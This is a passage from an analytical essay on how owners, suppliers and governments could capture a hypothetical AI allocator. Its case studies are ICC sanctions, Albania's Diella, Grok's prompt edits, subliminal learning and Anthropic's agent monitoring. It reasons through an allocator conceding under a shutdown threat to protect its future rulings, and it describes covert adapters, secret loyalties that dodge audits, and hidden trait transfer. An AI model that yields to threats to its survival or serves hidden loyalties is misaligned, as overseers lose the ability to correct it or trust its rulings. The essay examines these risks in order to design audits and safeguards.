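Rubio aimed the deadline at the member states more than at the judges, so a judge can't end the threat by ignoring it. He said he expected American allies to "rein in the court", and only the members can change its statute. The members met in The Hague from 30 November. Three diplomats told Reuters that there were no concrete proposals to amend the statute, but that they saw ways to clarify when the court can step in (*International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, carried by Arab News). One idea was to exempt soldiers on international missions. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of the members and then ratification, and JusticeInfo estimates that a vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest, eight months after the licence expires.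 Before April, then, the members can offer only a promise or a reinterpretation.

Such a threat works only while the services continue. Once the United States had cut the court off, the judges would have nothing more to lose from a ruling that the US government disliked. Carrying out the threat is useful mainly for destroying an institution or for showing others that the threat is serious.

Autistici/Inventati, an Italian hosting collective, shows how quickly that can happen. In August 2026 the State Department listed it as a terrorist organisation, accusing it of running digital infrastructure for violent militants. Italy had made no such finding. According to Cybernews, the collective lost its PayPal account, internet domain and Italian bank account, and within days it announced it was closing.

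### Suppliers who leave without an order

Companies can also stop serving a tribunal without being ordered to. Non-American firms may face liability if they cause an American to break the sanctions, for example by sending a payment through a US bank. They risk being sanctioned themselves if they give the court material support.

Even a small risk can be enough to make a supplier drop the court. Suppose a European hosting company earns 1 million euros from its contract with the court and has American business worth 200 million. If it sees a 2% chance of losing its American business because it serves the court, the expected loss is 4 million. Staying leaves it 3 million worse off on average, so a sensible manager would drop the contract even though the penalty would probably never come.

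One response is to make leaving expensive as well. A European Union blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, and the court's registrar has asked the EU to prepare such a measure. In the example, a guaranteed fine of more than 3 million euros would stop the company from leaving, but it would also put the company under conflicting orders from two governments. If the company estimated the American risk at 5% instead of 2%, the fine would have to exceed 9 million euros.

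Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights propose that the court open an account at the European Central Bank and use publicly owned banks with little exposure to US jurisdiction. This seems the better approach, because such banks have less reason to stop serving the court.

Withdrawals by partners have already done some harm. The director of the court's Trust Fund for Victims said a medical care project had fallen more than a year behind after a partner organisation pulled out because of the sanctions.

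### Whether any ruling has changed

There is no public evidence that the sanctions have changed a ruling. Netanyahu remains wanted by the court, and the trial of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte opened on 30 November. Reuters reports that the court has given lower priority to an investigation of alleged crimes by American soldiers in Afghanistan, but the prosecutor announced that decision in 2021, after an earlier round of US sanctions and well before the present ones. The prosecutor may also have had reasons other than the sanctions.

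The absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because judges deliberate in private and a prosecutor who quietly shelves an investigation produces no ruling to compare with an earlier one. By the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set, there is ample evidence of intent and action, since Rubio has announced both, but no demonstrated shift in what the court decides. The sanctions are an attempt to influence the court, and perhaps to capture it. The US government would reject that description, because in its view the court has exceeded its proper authority and the sanctions would push it back.

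The sanctions were aimed at the court's services, but they may also have worked as a form of input control by discouraging people from submitting evidence. The 2025 order forbids services to people under sanctions, and until November 2026 Americans with evidence to submit could reasonably fear that this included them. That month a federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, ruled that the US Constitution protects people and groups who want to give the court evidence. He also upheld the president's authority to issue the order, but let three of the court's judges continue their claims against Rubio (Russak-Hoffman, 2026, *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*).

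### An allocator can't work on paper

If all the court's computers failed, its judges could probably keep working for weeks by reading printed files, meeting in person and signing judgments by hand, but an AI allocator would stop immediately if its computers failed. It also couldn't fall back on savings, as the court did when it paid salaries early. Its guardians could store copies of its weights, much as the court can keep a copy of openDesk, but not the computing power to run them.

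Suppose the owner of the building in the electricity dispute schedules no maintenance, but announces that the allocator's hosting contract runs until Friday and that renewal depends on "meaningful progress" over the data centre's power supply. An allocator with no fear of being switched off might still give way to protect its later rulings. Suppose a correct ruling is worth one unit more than the default division, a concession is worth no more than the default, and 50 further disputes lie ahead. If the allocator rules for the town, it gains one unit now, but with probability p it loses the 50 units its later rulings would have been worth. Giving way looks better whenever 50p is greater than 1, which means whenever the chance of a shutdown is above 2%.

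That reasoning fails if the owner repeats the threat at every dispute. An allocator that always gave way would then produce nothing better than the default, so keeping it running would gain nothing. Its designers could therefore require it to ignore its own survival in every ruling, which is roughly what Akane promised on behalf of the court. This would protect the rulings as long as the allocator kept running, but the owner could still pressure the founders to amend the charter to save it, just as the pressure on the court has fallen on its member states.

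Auditors would also need a different test for this kind of influence, because the owner has not touched the allocator's weights and comparing the old and new ones would not detect it. They could run a test that is impossible with a human judge, in which they give the same allocator the same dispute twice, once with news of the threat in its files and once without, and see whether the division changes.

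How much a second supplier helps depends on who can put pressure on it. If two hosts each have a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both withdraw is 1%. If a single government can frighten both into withdrawing at once, the chance is close to 10% and the second contract adds almost no protection. Hosts in different countries might still use the same bank, buy the same chips or depend on customers in the same market. Prost lost her cards even though they came from issuers in two countries. Running the allocator at several sites would help only if the sites did not share such a weak point.

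## Albania's AI minister Diella and the agency that runs it

Under Albania's plan for an AI minister, the system would judge tenders, in which companies bid for public contracts. The state agency that built and ran the system also spent large sums through tenders of this kind. This raised a harder problem than the International Criminal Court faces with its software suppliers, which have no case before it.

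On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included Diella, an AI system. According to Reuters (2025), Diella would manage and award every public tender in which the government hires private companies, and Rama said this would help make tenders "100% free of corruption". If Diella had taken on this job, it would have been a real public AI allocator, limited to dividing contracts among companies. It is still the closest example so far.

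Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission's annual reports regularly criticise corruption in its public purchasing. Rama calls Albania a country of cousins, where everybody knows somebody. He argued that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and does not fear reprisals, as quoted in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). The people who run the technology can still be influenced through friendships, favours and threats.

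### A chatbot with a cabinet post

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built and runs it. AKSHI manages the state's digital infrastructure and reports directly to the prime minister, as Anliker notes in the Swiss newspaper NZZ. Microsoft helped the agency build the chatbot, which uses a Microsoft service that rents out OpenAI's models, according to anticor.world (2025). Albania therefore depends on an American supplier, as the court in The Hague did, but AKSHI presumably controls the assistant's instructions and the records it can read.

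Diella's legal powers never matched the announcement. Parliament approved the cabinet on 18 September 2025, after watching a recorded speech in which the avatar promised decisions free of favouritism and corruption. A decree the next day made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system. Kayser-Bril concluded in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was not really part of the government. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own, and that the government never named anyone to be legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court to settle who would be legally responsible.

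Rama has also described a much smaller role for Diella. El País quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to it, not final decisions. The government says human officials will always make the final decision on a tender.

In practice Diella mostly helps people fill in forms. In November 2026 Rama announced that it could handle 19 services on e-Albania by voice command, according to Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama*. Two months earlier the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's part in public tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads the Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was "still in development". Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called Diella a standard electronic service with a human face and a name. No public report up to mid-November 2026 identifies a tender that Diella decided.

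### The plan for AI in procurement

The government is still working on the larger idea, an AI procurement system. Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* reports Rama as saying that local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications for it, that the World Bank had approved them, and that building could begin. He also said that a specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator, now ran tenders instead of the ministries.

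It is uncertain when Albania will start using AI in procurement. On 7 October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said it would begin within the autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026). An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as the autumn of "next year", which could mean 2026 or 2027.

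Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement on 17 November. AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that companies no longer have to collect papers for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve*. But he said work on the system was only starting, so AI can have played at most a small part in tenders that autumn. A second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella and focus on procurement. Rama called a process run entirely by AI a complicated dream of his, according to 24 Ore's *Rama*.

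These jobs could carry a lot of power, even though they sound modest compared with awarding every tender. Suppose the system marks some bidders as risky, and busy officials, who may overrule it, accept 95 of every 100 warnings without checking. Whoever sets the criteria for risk then has most of the power to exclude a company, even though a human signs every decision. The same could happen with an AI allocator whose charter called it an adviser. An observer would have to count how often officials depart from the system's advice to know how much authority it has.

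### The case against AKSHI's leaders

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. The prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). SPAK accuses two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of directing the scheme.

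The investigation began with 12 tenders, mostly for maintaining servers that state institutions use. Investigators believed that bidders may have dictated the criteria for winning, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*. The investigation covered 19 tenders worth about €59 million by the time police arrested Agasi on 26 August 2026, after searching for him for about eight months, the Greek newspaper Proto Thema reported.

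The most violent allegation concerns Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur whose company had filed complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. In August 2025, a month before Rama presented his AI minister, men in a car with a police siren abducted Meçe. One wore a uniform and claimed to represent SPAK. Meçe later said they put a hood over his head, threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints, and released him once he agreed. Prosecutors suspect that the group behind the rigged tenders organised the abduction, according to 24 Ore's *OCCRP*.

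That article summarises an investigation published in August 2026 by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), an international network of journalists. OCCRP reported that prosecutors accuse AKSHI officials of taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. It also reported that the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. AKSHI and the prime minister's office did not answer OCCRP's questions.

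These are still allegations. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors have brought charges but had not indicted anybody when OCCRP published its report, and no court had convicted anyone. The investigation was still open in September. Karçanaj, Delibashi and Agasi deny the charges. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

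### An operator with a stake

AKSHI is a big customer for technology companies. Tirana Times cites public spending data showing that the agency awarded about 2.1 billion lek (roughly €21 million) in contracts just to companies linked to Beqiraj. If Diella had judged every public tender, as the government first announced, AKSHI would have maintained the system that decided who won its own contracts.

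AKSHI as an institution gains nothing from overpaying for server maintenance. If the prosecutors are right, the gain went to particular officials and the companies that paid them. The staff who hold an operator's passwords can have interests that the institution doesn't share, so knowing whether the operator is a public body or a private company doesn't settle whether it has a stake.

Albania could partly resolve the conflict of interest in tenders by having somebody else judge AKSHI's purchases. An AI allocator could not avoid the conflict so easily. In the electricity dispute, the allocator shares a building with the digital minds, so a ruling that cuts the building's supply could also affect the allocator's own power and its operator's income. The founders could give the allocator a separate supply, but somebody would have to decide how large it should be.

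There is no evidence so far that anyone manipulated Diella's outputs. The Spanish news agency EFE, in a report carried by ABC Color, said there were no signs that anyone had used the platform for irregularities. But Diella has no known rulings on tenders, so there may have been nothing to manipulate. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether people would capture an AI allocator by altering it.

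The AKSHI case is better evidence of what a dishonest operator could do without altering the AI. Suppose three companies offer to maintain a set of servers for €3 million, €3.4 million and €4 million. An official has required the winner to have serviced that exact model for ten years, and only the most expensive company has. An AI system that applies the criteria correctly would reject the two cheaper bids, and the state would pay €1 million more than it needed to. Nobody would find a fault in the weights or the system prompt, because the bias is in the tender documents. This is input control, and the alleged dictation of criteria at AKSHI would have worked the same way.

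### Whether a fixed procedure helps

The best argument for using AI here is that a fixed procedure leaves officials less room for favours. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* criticises the project but also argues that standardised processes could weaken patronage networks and limit human discretion. A system that read thousands of tenders could also look for requirements that only one company can meet, and might have flagged the ten-year rule before anyone bid.

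Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, said in February 2026 that it was too early to judge Diella, and that people should judge it by whether it detects irregularities among bidders. According to Alfapress's translation of a *New York Times* report, he also said that the government did not interfere in the investigation of AKSHI. If so, this matters because prosecutors who can arrest the people running an AI system are a safeguard that no software feature can replace.

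But the prosecutors' freedom to act against senior figures had limits. El País reported in February that Rama was refusing to let parliament lift the immunity of his deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, whom SPAK had accused of violating equality in public tenders. Her case is separate from AKSHI's, and the accusations in both are allegations.

The critics mostly accept that software can apply rules consistently, but they object to who controls what goes into it. Erjon Curraj, a digital transformation expert, told OCCRP that even the most advanced system depends on the people who build it, feed it data, maintain it and check its results. He said the main question is who controls the data and who guarantees its integrity. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warned that AI in a system without integrity could become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuses.

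Both sides could be right, since reducing the discretion of many officials can increase the power of a few. If ten ministries each run their own tenders and a dishonest company can gain €1 million by corrupting any one of them, it needs ten deals to gain €10 million, and any of the ten officials might report it. If one AI system handles all the tenders, the company could gain the whole €10 million by corrupting the person who maintains it. Centralisation is worthwhile only if outsiders watch that person much more closely than they watched the ministries.

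Rama has promised that companies that lose will be able to check every page of the process by hand, and that the process will not be "closed off on Diella's screen", as quoted in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. This outside scrutiny is a sensible safeguard, because losing bidders know the industry and have a financial reason to look carefully.

But it works only if losing bidders can complain safely. Suppose they would normally expose half of all rigged awards. That would deter the contractor in the earlier example of altering an allocator, for whom a chance of about a third was enough. If threats silence four out of five losing bidders, the chance of exposure falls to 10%, and rigging becomes profitable again. The alleged abduction of Meçe would have had this effect on AKSHI's tenders, whether a committee or an AI system chose the winners. The suspension of a senior Tirana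 police officer, suspected of protecting the group, suggests why a threatened bidder might not have trusted the police.

A digital mind with a complaint about an allocator would be easier to silence than Meçe was, because the owner of its hardware could pause it. Auditors would therefore need to examine some rulings without waiting for a complaint. If they checked 40% of rulings at random and caught every corrupt one they checked, each corrupt ruling would have at least a 40% chance of being exposed, even if nobody dared to complain.

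## Grok and the power to change a model after release

Grok offers more evidence than Diella about what happens when an owner alters an AI system that is already in use. It is a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it answers questions publicly on the social network X, where anyone can compare its answers over time. Grok does not divide resources, but xAI can change its weights or system prompt whenever it likes, as the owner of an allocator could. In 2025 the prompt changed several times in ways that protected Musk or suited his politics.

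### The changes of 2025

In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI let anyone read. The line told the chatbot to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", Fortune (2025) reported. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this and said an employee had added the line without asking anyone at the company, expecting it to help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also called the change "obviously not in line with our values", according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). xAI removed the line after users complained.

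The line was in Grok's instructions for searching the web, and it kept out some of the evidence about Musk without telling Grok what to conclude. The contractor in the electricity dispute could do the same by telling the allocator to skip any log containing a report of distress. The digital minds could then submit as many of these logs as they liked without affecting the ruling.

On 14 May Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorised modification" to the prompt that morning, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to IT-Online. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub,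 add extra checks on employees who edit them, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

By early July the prompt included an instruction to assume that some media information is biased, Fortune (2025) reported. This matched Musk's complaint that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Grok soon told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. xAI later withdrew prompt changes after Grok gave racist answers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

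xAI released a new model, Grok 4, in the same month. Users found that when they asked for its opinion on a disputed subject, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before it answered. xAI explained on X that the model had no opinion of its own to give, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said and matched its answer to that. xAI then changed the prompt to discourage this.

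If xAI's explanation is right, nobody told Grok 4 to copy Musk's opinions. If an allocator copied its owner's opinions in the same way, the owner could influence a ruling just by publishing an opinion about the case, and an investigator who searched the allocator's instructions for a bias would not find one.

Outsiders can't verify what xAI said about February and May either. If it was true, one employee could change what Grok told everybody on X, and if it was false, the company's managers made the changes and blamed somebody else.

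### What the changes did to Grok's answers

The New York Times measured the effect in September 2025, using 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters sent the questions to Grok through its API, which lets other programs use the model directly, and added the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that they asked each question repeatedly. Repetition matters because a language model's answers to the same question can vary even when nobody has altered the model.

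By 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about the government or the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Later changes brought Grok back closer to neutral, according to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

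So Musk, who had complained that Grok was too "woke", had only rough control over it. A broad instruction about the media apparently changes the model's answers on subjects the instruction's author wasn't thinking of.

The mixed result also matters for auditing an allocator, because a net figure can hide individual changes. Of the answers to 41 questions, at least 21 moved right and about 14 moved left. An auditor who subtracted one from the other would report a net shift of about seven, even though some 35 answers had changed. An allocator might similarly take electricity from some digital minds and give others more freedom to copy themselves, while barely changing the minds' average share. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the rulings case by case.

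The Times could run its test because it had xAI's old prompts, but it did not have the old weights, which xAI keeps. If xAI had also retrained the model between February and July, adding the February prompt to a later model would not recreate the February Grok. The test also can't show which version was closest to the truth. Musk presents Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", and he could describe a move to the right as correcting an earlier bias.

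### Changing the prompt or the weights

An employee can edit a system prompt in minutes, the new version can apply to every conversation at once, and restoring the old text undoes the change. The company can also publish the prompt, as xAI did on GitHub, but readers have to trust that the same text is running on its servers.

Retraining usually takes longer, because somebody has to gather examples, pay for computing time and test the result. Readers could not see a bias in the new weights even if they were published. Nobody can run the training backwards, so the only sure way to undo it is to restore a saved copy of the old weights, which also discards any improvements made since.

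Some retraining is nearly as quick and reversible as an edit to the prompt. Developers often use a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is one of the model's original grids of weights, and W is the grid the model uses after training. B and A are two much thinner grids. The rank r sets how thin they are, and α scales what they add to W₀. A W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. With r set to 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

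A contractor could attach such an adapter to the allocator for the two days of the electricity dispute and then remove it. An auditor who compared the weights from the week before and the week after would find them identical. To detect the change, the auditor would need a reliable record of what was running when the allocator ruled.

An auditor who had the adapter might be able to learn what it did. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a hidden trait from an adapter alone, by comparing the adapter with directions in the original model that correspond to particular words. The method looks promising for a simple trait that one word can name, but a tendency to discount distress when electricity is scarce would probably be harder to find.

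Publishing the prompt is still worth doing because it makes it more likely that somebody notices a bad instruction. But it protects an allocator poorly on its own, because a controller who knows that the public reads the prompt and nobody inspects the weights will put the bias in the weights.

### Customers

A buyer can press for changes without access to the model. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI output. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem must pay for the removal of its model. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the principles in their contracts. The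 order lets vendors show how their models work by disclosing system prompts and similar documents, and it discourages agencies from demanding the weights.

The order doesn't oblige a company to sell to the government. How much it affects other customers depends on what it costs to keep two versions of a model. Suppose a vendor earns $10 million a year from the government and $90 million from other customers, and the change the government wants would lose it 4% of that other revenue. Refusing would cost the vendor $10 million a year, while making the change for everybody would cost $3.6 million. If a separate prompt for government users is enough, it costs almost nothing, and other customers keep the model they had. If the change requires a second set of weights that costs $5 million a year to maintain, the vendor loses less by giving everybody the government's version.

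Governments have good reasons to set conditions on what they buy, and a public order with general terms is much more open than a quiet request to a supplier. But the buyer also decides what counts as neutral. If the town in the electricity dispute paid the contractor who maintains the allocator, it could ask for more "neutral" treatment of distress reports when the contract came up for renewal, without anyone from the town touching the system. Digital minds with no money or legal standing could not make a competing offer.

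### The case for speed

xAI needed the power to change Grok quickly in order to repair it. In February, Babuschkin said, the company acted immediately once people had pointed out the instruction. A committee that met monthly would have left it in place for weeks.

Delay could be much worse with an allocator. Suppose a fault reduces the electricity supply to minds that think a thousand times faster than humans, leaving them conscious but unable to work or communicate. If engineers need six hours to get permission for a repair, the minds spend 250 subjective days in that state. Their own representatives would surely want someone to have the authority to act at once.

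In February and May, however, the fault was a fast change that nobody had properly reviewed, and restoring the old prompt was enough to fix it. An operator could be allowed to restore the last approved version immediately, while new instructions would have to wait for approval, regardless of who gives it. The limit to the last version matters because an operator that could choose among twenty earlier ones could pick the one most favourable to the data centre and call that a repair.

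Restoring an old version doesn't help if it has the same fault. For example, someone might discover a wording that makes every past version of the allocator grant whatever a claimant asks for. The operator could then stop the allocator until a new version was ready, but the default division would apply in the meantime, and one side may prefer that division. The case for acting quickly is much stronger for undoing a change than for making one.

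### Loyalty to a few people

Humans in general do not have the power to change a model after release. Grok's users could complain about its instructions, but apparently a single employee at xAI could rewrite them. The public could see the changes only because the company had chosen to publish its prompts.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a more extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a country. One of their concerns is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but covertly serves a few people. In a summary of the paper, they write that a chief executive could use AI's skill at research and hacking to instil "secret loyalties that others cannot detect".

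This warning is about future systems. The Grok episodes aren't an example of it, because users could read the February instruction and watch Grok 4 look up Musk's posts. A secretly loyal allocator would behave well nearly all the time. Suppose it rules fairly except when a case affects one director's private income, which happens in one dispute in a thousand. A test of 41 randomly chosen disputes, the same as the number of questions the Times had, would have a 4% chance of including such a case. With a thousand disputes the chance rises to 63%, but even then a single odd ruling would be easy to overlook.

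An auditor would do better to write 41 disputes that all affect the director's income and run each one with and without the director's stake. The auditor would need to know what the director owns, and might also have to guess which director to worry about.

Davidson and colleagues propose remedies including rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and wider access to the most advanced systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. For an allocator, that could mean using three models from three companies and requiring two to agree on each ruling, so that one disloyal model could not decide a case alone. But the models would be less independent than they appear if the suppliers had all started from the same freely available model or trained on text written by one another's models.

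### Traits that pass from one model to another

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers take a model, called the teacher, and give it a system prompt saying that it loves a certain animal.
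2. They have the teacher continue lists of numbers, and they discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They train a fresh copy of the original model, called the student, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the prompt about the animal.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which the teacher preferred owls and the student came to prefer them too. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

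Nief and colleagues ran the experiment on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 10,000 lists of numbers. They asked the student model each of 50 questions 100 times. Before training, 8.9% of its answers mentioned a wolf. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, up to 50.4% did. But when the researchers removed Qwen's usual system prompt during testing, the same student's figure was only 12.9%. They also found that the effect depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights instead. They regard it as a fragile by-product of LoRA.

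Blank and colleagues propose an explanation for how numbers can transmit a liking for owls. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate values called activations. The prompt about owls shifts these values in roughly the same way each time. This shift makes the teacher talk about owls and slightly alters which numbers it picks. A student trained to imitate these numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it the liking for owls. To test this, the researchers cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, and nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared.

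This explanation implies that teacher and student should be versions of the same model for a trait to pass, because a different model would represent owls by a different shift. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* summarizes the original finding in similar terms, saying that a trait passes as long as developers made teacher and student from the same trained model, called the base model.

More recent work suggests that a shared base helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small models called Pythia. It counted a run as a success if the student favoured the target animal more strongly than all the comparison students, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When the teacher and student had the same base, 97% of runs succeeded, and in half of those the probability that the student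 would name the animal rose by at least 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student had started from different random weights and read their training text in a different order, 19% succeeded, whereas chance alone would rarely have produced more than about 2%. The typical gain was 0.8 points, though one student gained 61.

Tang and colleagues also found the effect when training all the weights of a Pythia model, which contradicts the claim that it occurs only with LoRA. The results may differ because the teams used different models and settings. Pythia is tiny by current standards, so neither result is much evidence of how strong the effect would be in a system capable of running an allocator.

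Carefully reading the training data might not prevent a transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training lists with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number at the start of a reply. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, even though a human checking those lists would see random numbers.

Suppose the allocator and some of the digital minds in the data centre share a base model. The contractor periodically retrains the allocator on past cases, including the minds' own logs, after deleting any arguments for more electricity. If the minds strongly favour computation over heating, the allocator might pick up that preference anyway. Evidence that a party supplied for one ruling would then influence all later rulings, so control over inputs would also give that party weak control over retraining.

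Such a transfer might not matter much. Some traits don't pass to the student. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals, and four of them, including rabbits and frogs, had no effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* adds that studies with an owl-loving teacher can't show whether the student has acquired the preference or only the concept of an owl. Similarly, an allocator could mention computation more often without giving digital minds more power. The founders could also reduce the risk by choosing a base model that none of the claimants shares.

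### AI systems that do the training

Transfer through data could happen without anyone deciding to retrain the allocator in a particular direction. AI systems also increasingly do the retraining, under human instructions. The best figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

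Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces the figure as a measure of how far AI is building its own next version. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains its scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, a range that includes tasks where the AI does large portions under close direction. None of the measured work was at AL5.

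Anthropic produced these numbers itself, from internal records such as Slack messages. The 26% also covers research and development as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much of a new Claude model's training is led by Claude.

Outsiders have had some chance to check. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so the public still has to take much of the case on trust.

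Human supervision of this work is limited in places. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about 21,000 out of a billion that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passed about 50 of them to humans. That may be a sensible use of scarce human attention if the automated review picks the transcripts that most need it.

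Anthropic expects humans to play a smaller part in building its models. Jack Clark, one of its founders, wrote in June 2026 that "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it", with no human involvement, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). He described this as a possibility, and it hasn't happened yet.

An allocator's maintainers would probably work like other AI developers. An engineer might ask an AI agent to train the allocator to write shorter rulings. The agent would write the training examples, run the training and report that the rulings were 30% shorter, and the engineer would approve the result. The engineer would officially have retrained the allocator, but the agent would have chosen every example. If the agent and the allocator shared a base model, the examples could also pass on traits that neither the engineer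 nor the agent had noticed.

Humans may therefore lose control of retraining even if the law gives it to them, but that control would not automatically pass to digital minds. A student model that names wolves more often has not begun to promote anyone's interests, and Anthropic's figures give no evidence that Claude uses its part in the research to win resources for digital minds as a group.

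## Do AI judges favour other AI systems?

An allocator could favour one side before anyone threatens, alters or misleads it. The closest evidence comes from AI judges, which are current language models that people use to score or choose between submissions.

An AI judge might prefer a digital claimant's case for three different reasons. It might favour machine-written prose, whichever side the prose supports. It might recognise and favour text that it wrote itself. Or it might give extra weight to the interests of AI systems. Only the third is a bias towards digital claimants themselves, but a preference for machine-written prose could lead to the same rulings if digital minds wrote their own briefs and humans wrote theirs without AI.

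### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5. The models had to recommend products, scientific papers and films from written descriptions. For each of 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films, a model saw one description by a human and one by a language model, and picked one. To keep the facts the same for the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human advertisement to a list of features, and a model then wrote a new description from that list. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. The percentages show how often each group picked the item with the machine-written description:

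| Items | Writer | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The machine descriptions might have been better, in which case humans should have preferred them about as often as the models did. For products, humans clearly didn't. The gap between humans and models is much smaller for papers and films, and there is none for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

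Only six people rated each type of item, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary. The human raters could also say they had no preference, while the models had to choose. That difference probably explains little of the gap. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier round of the experiment, in which the raters expressed no preference in only 17 of 214 choices about GPT-4's product descriptions.

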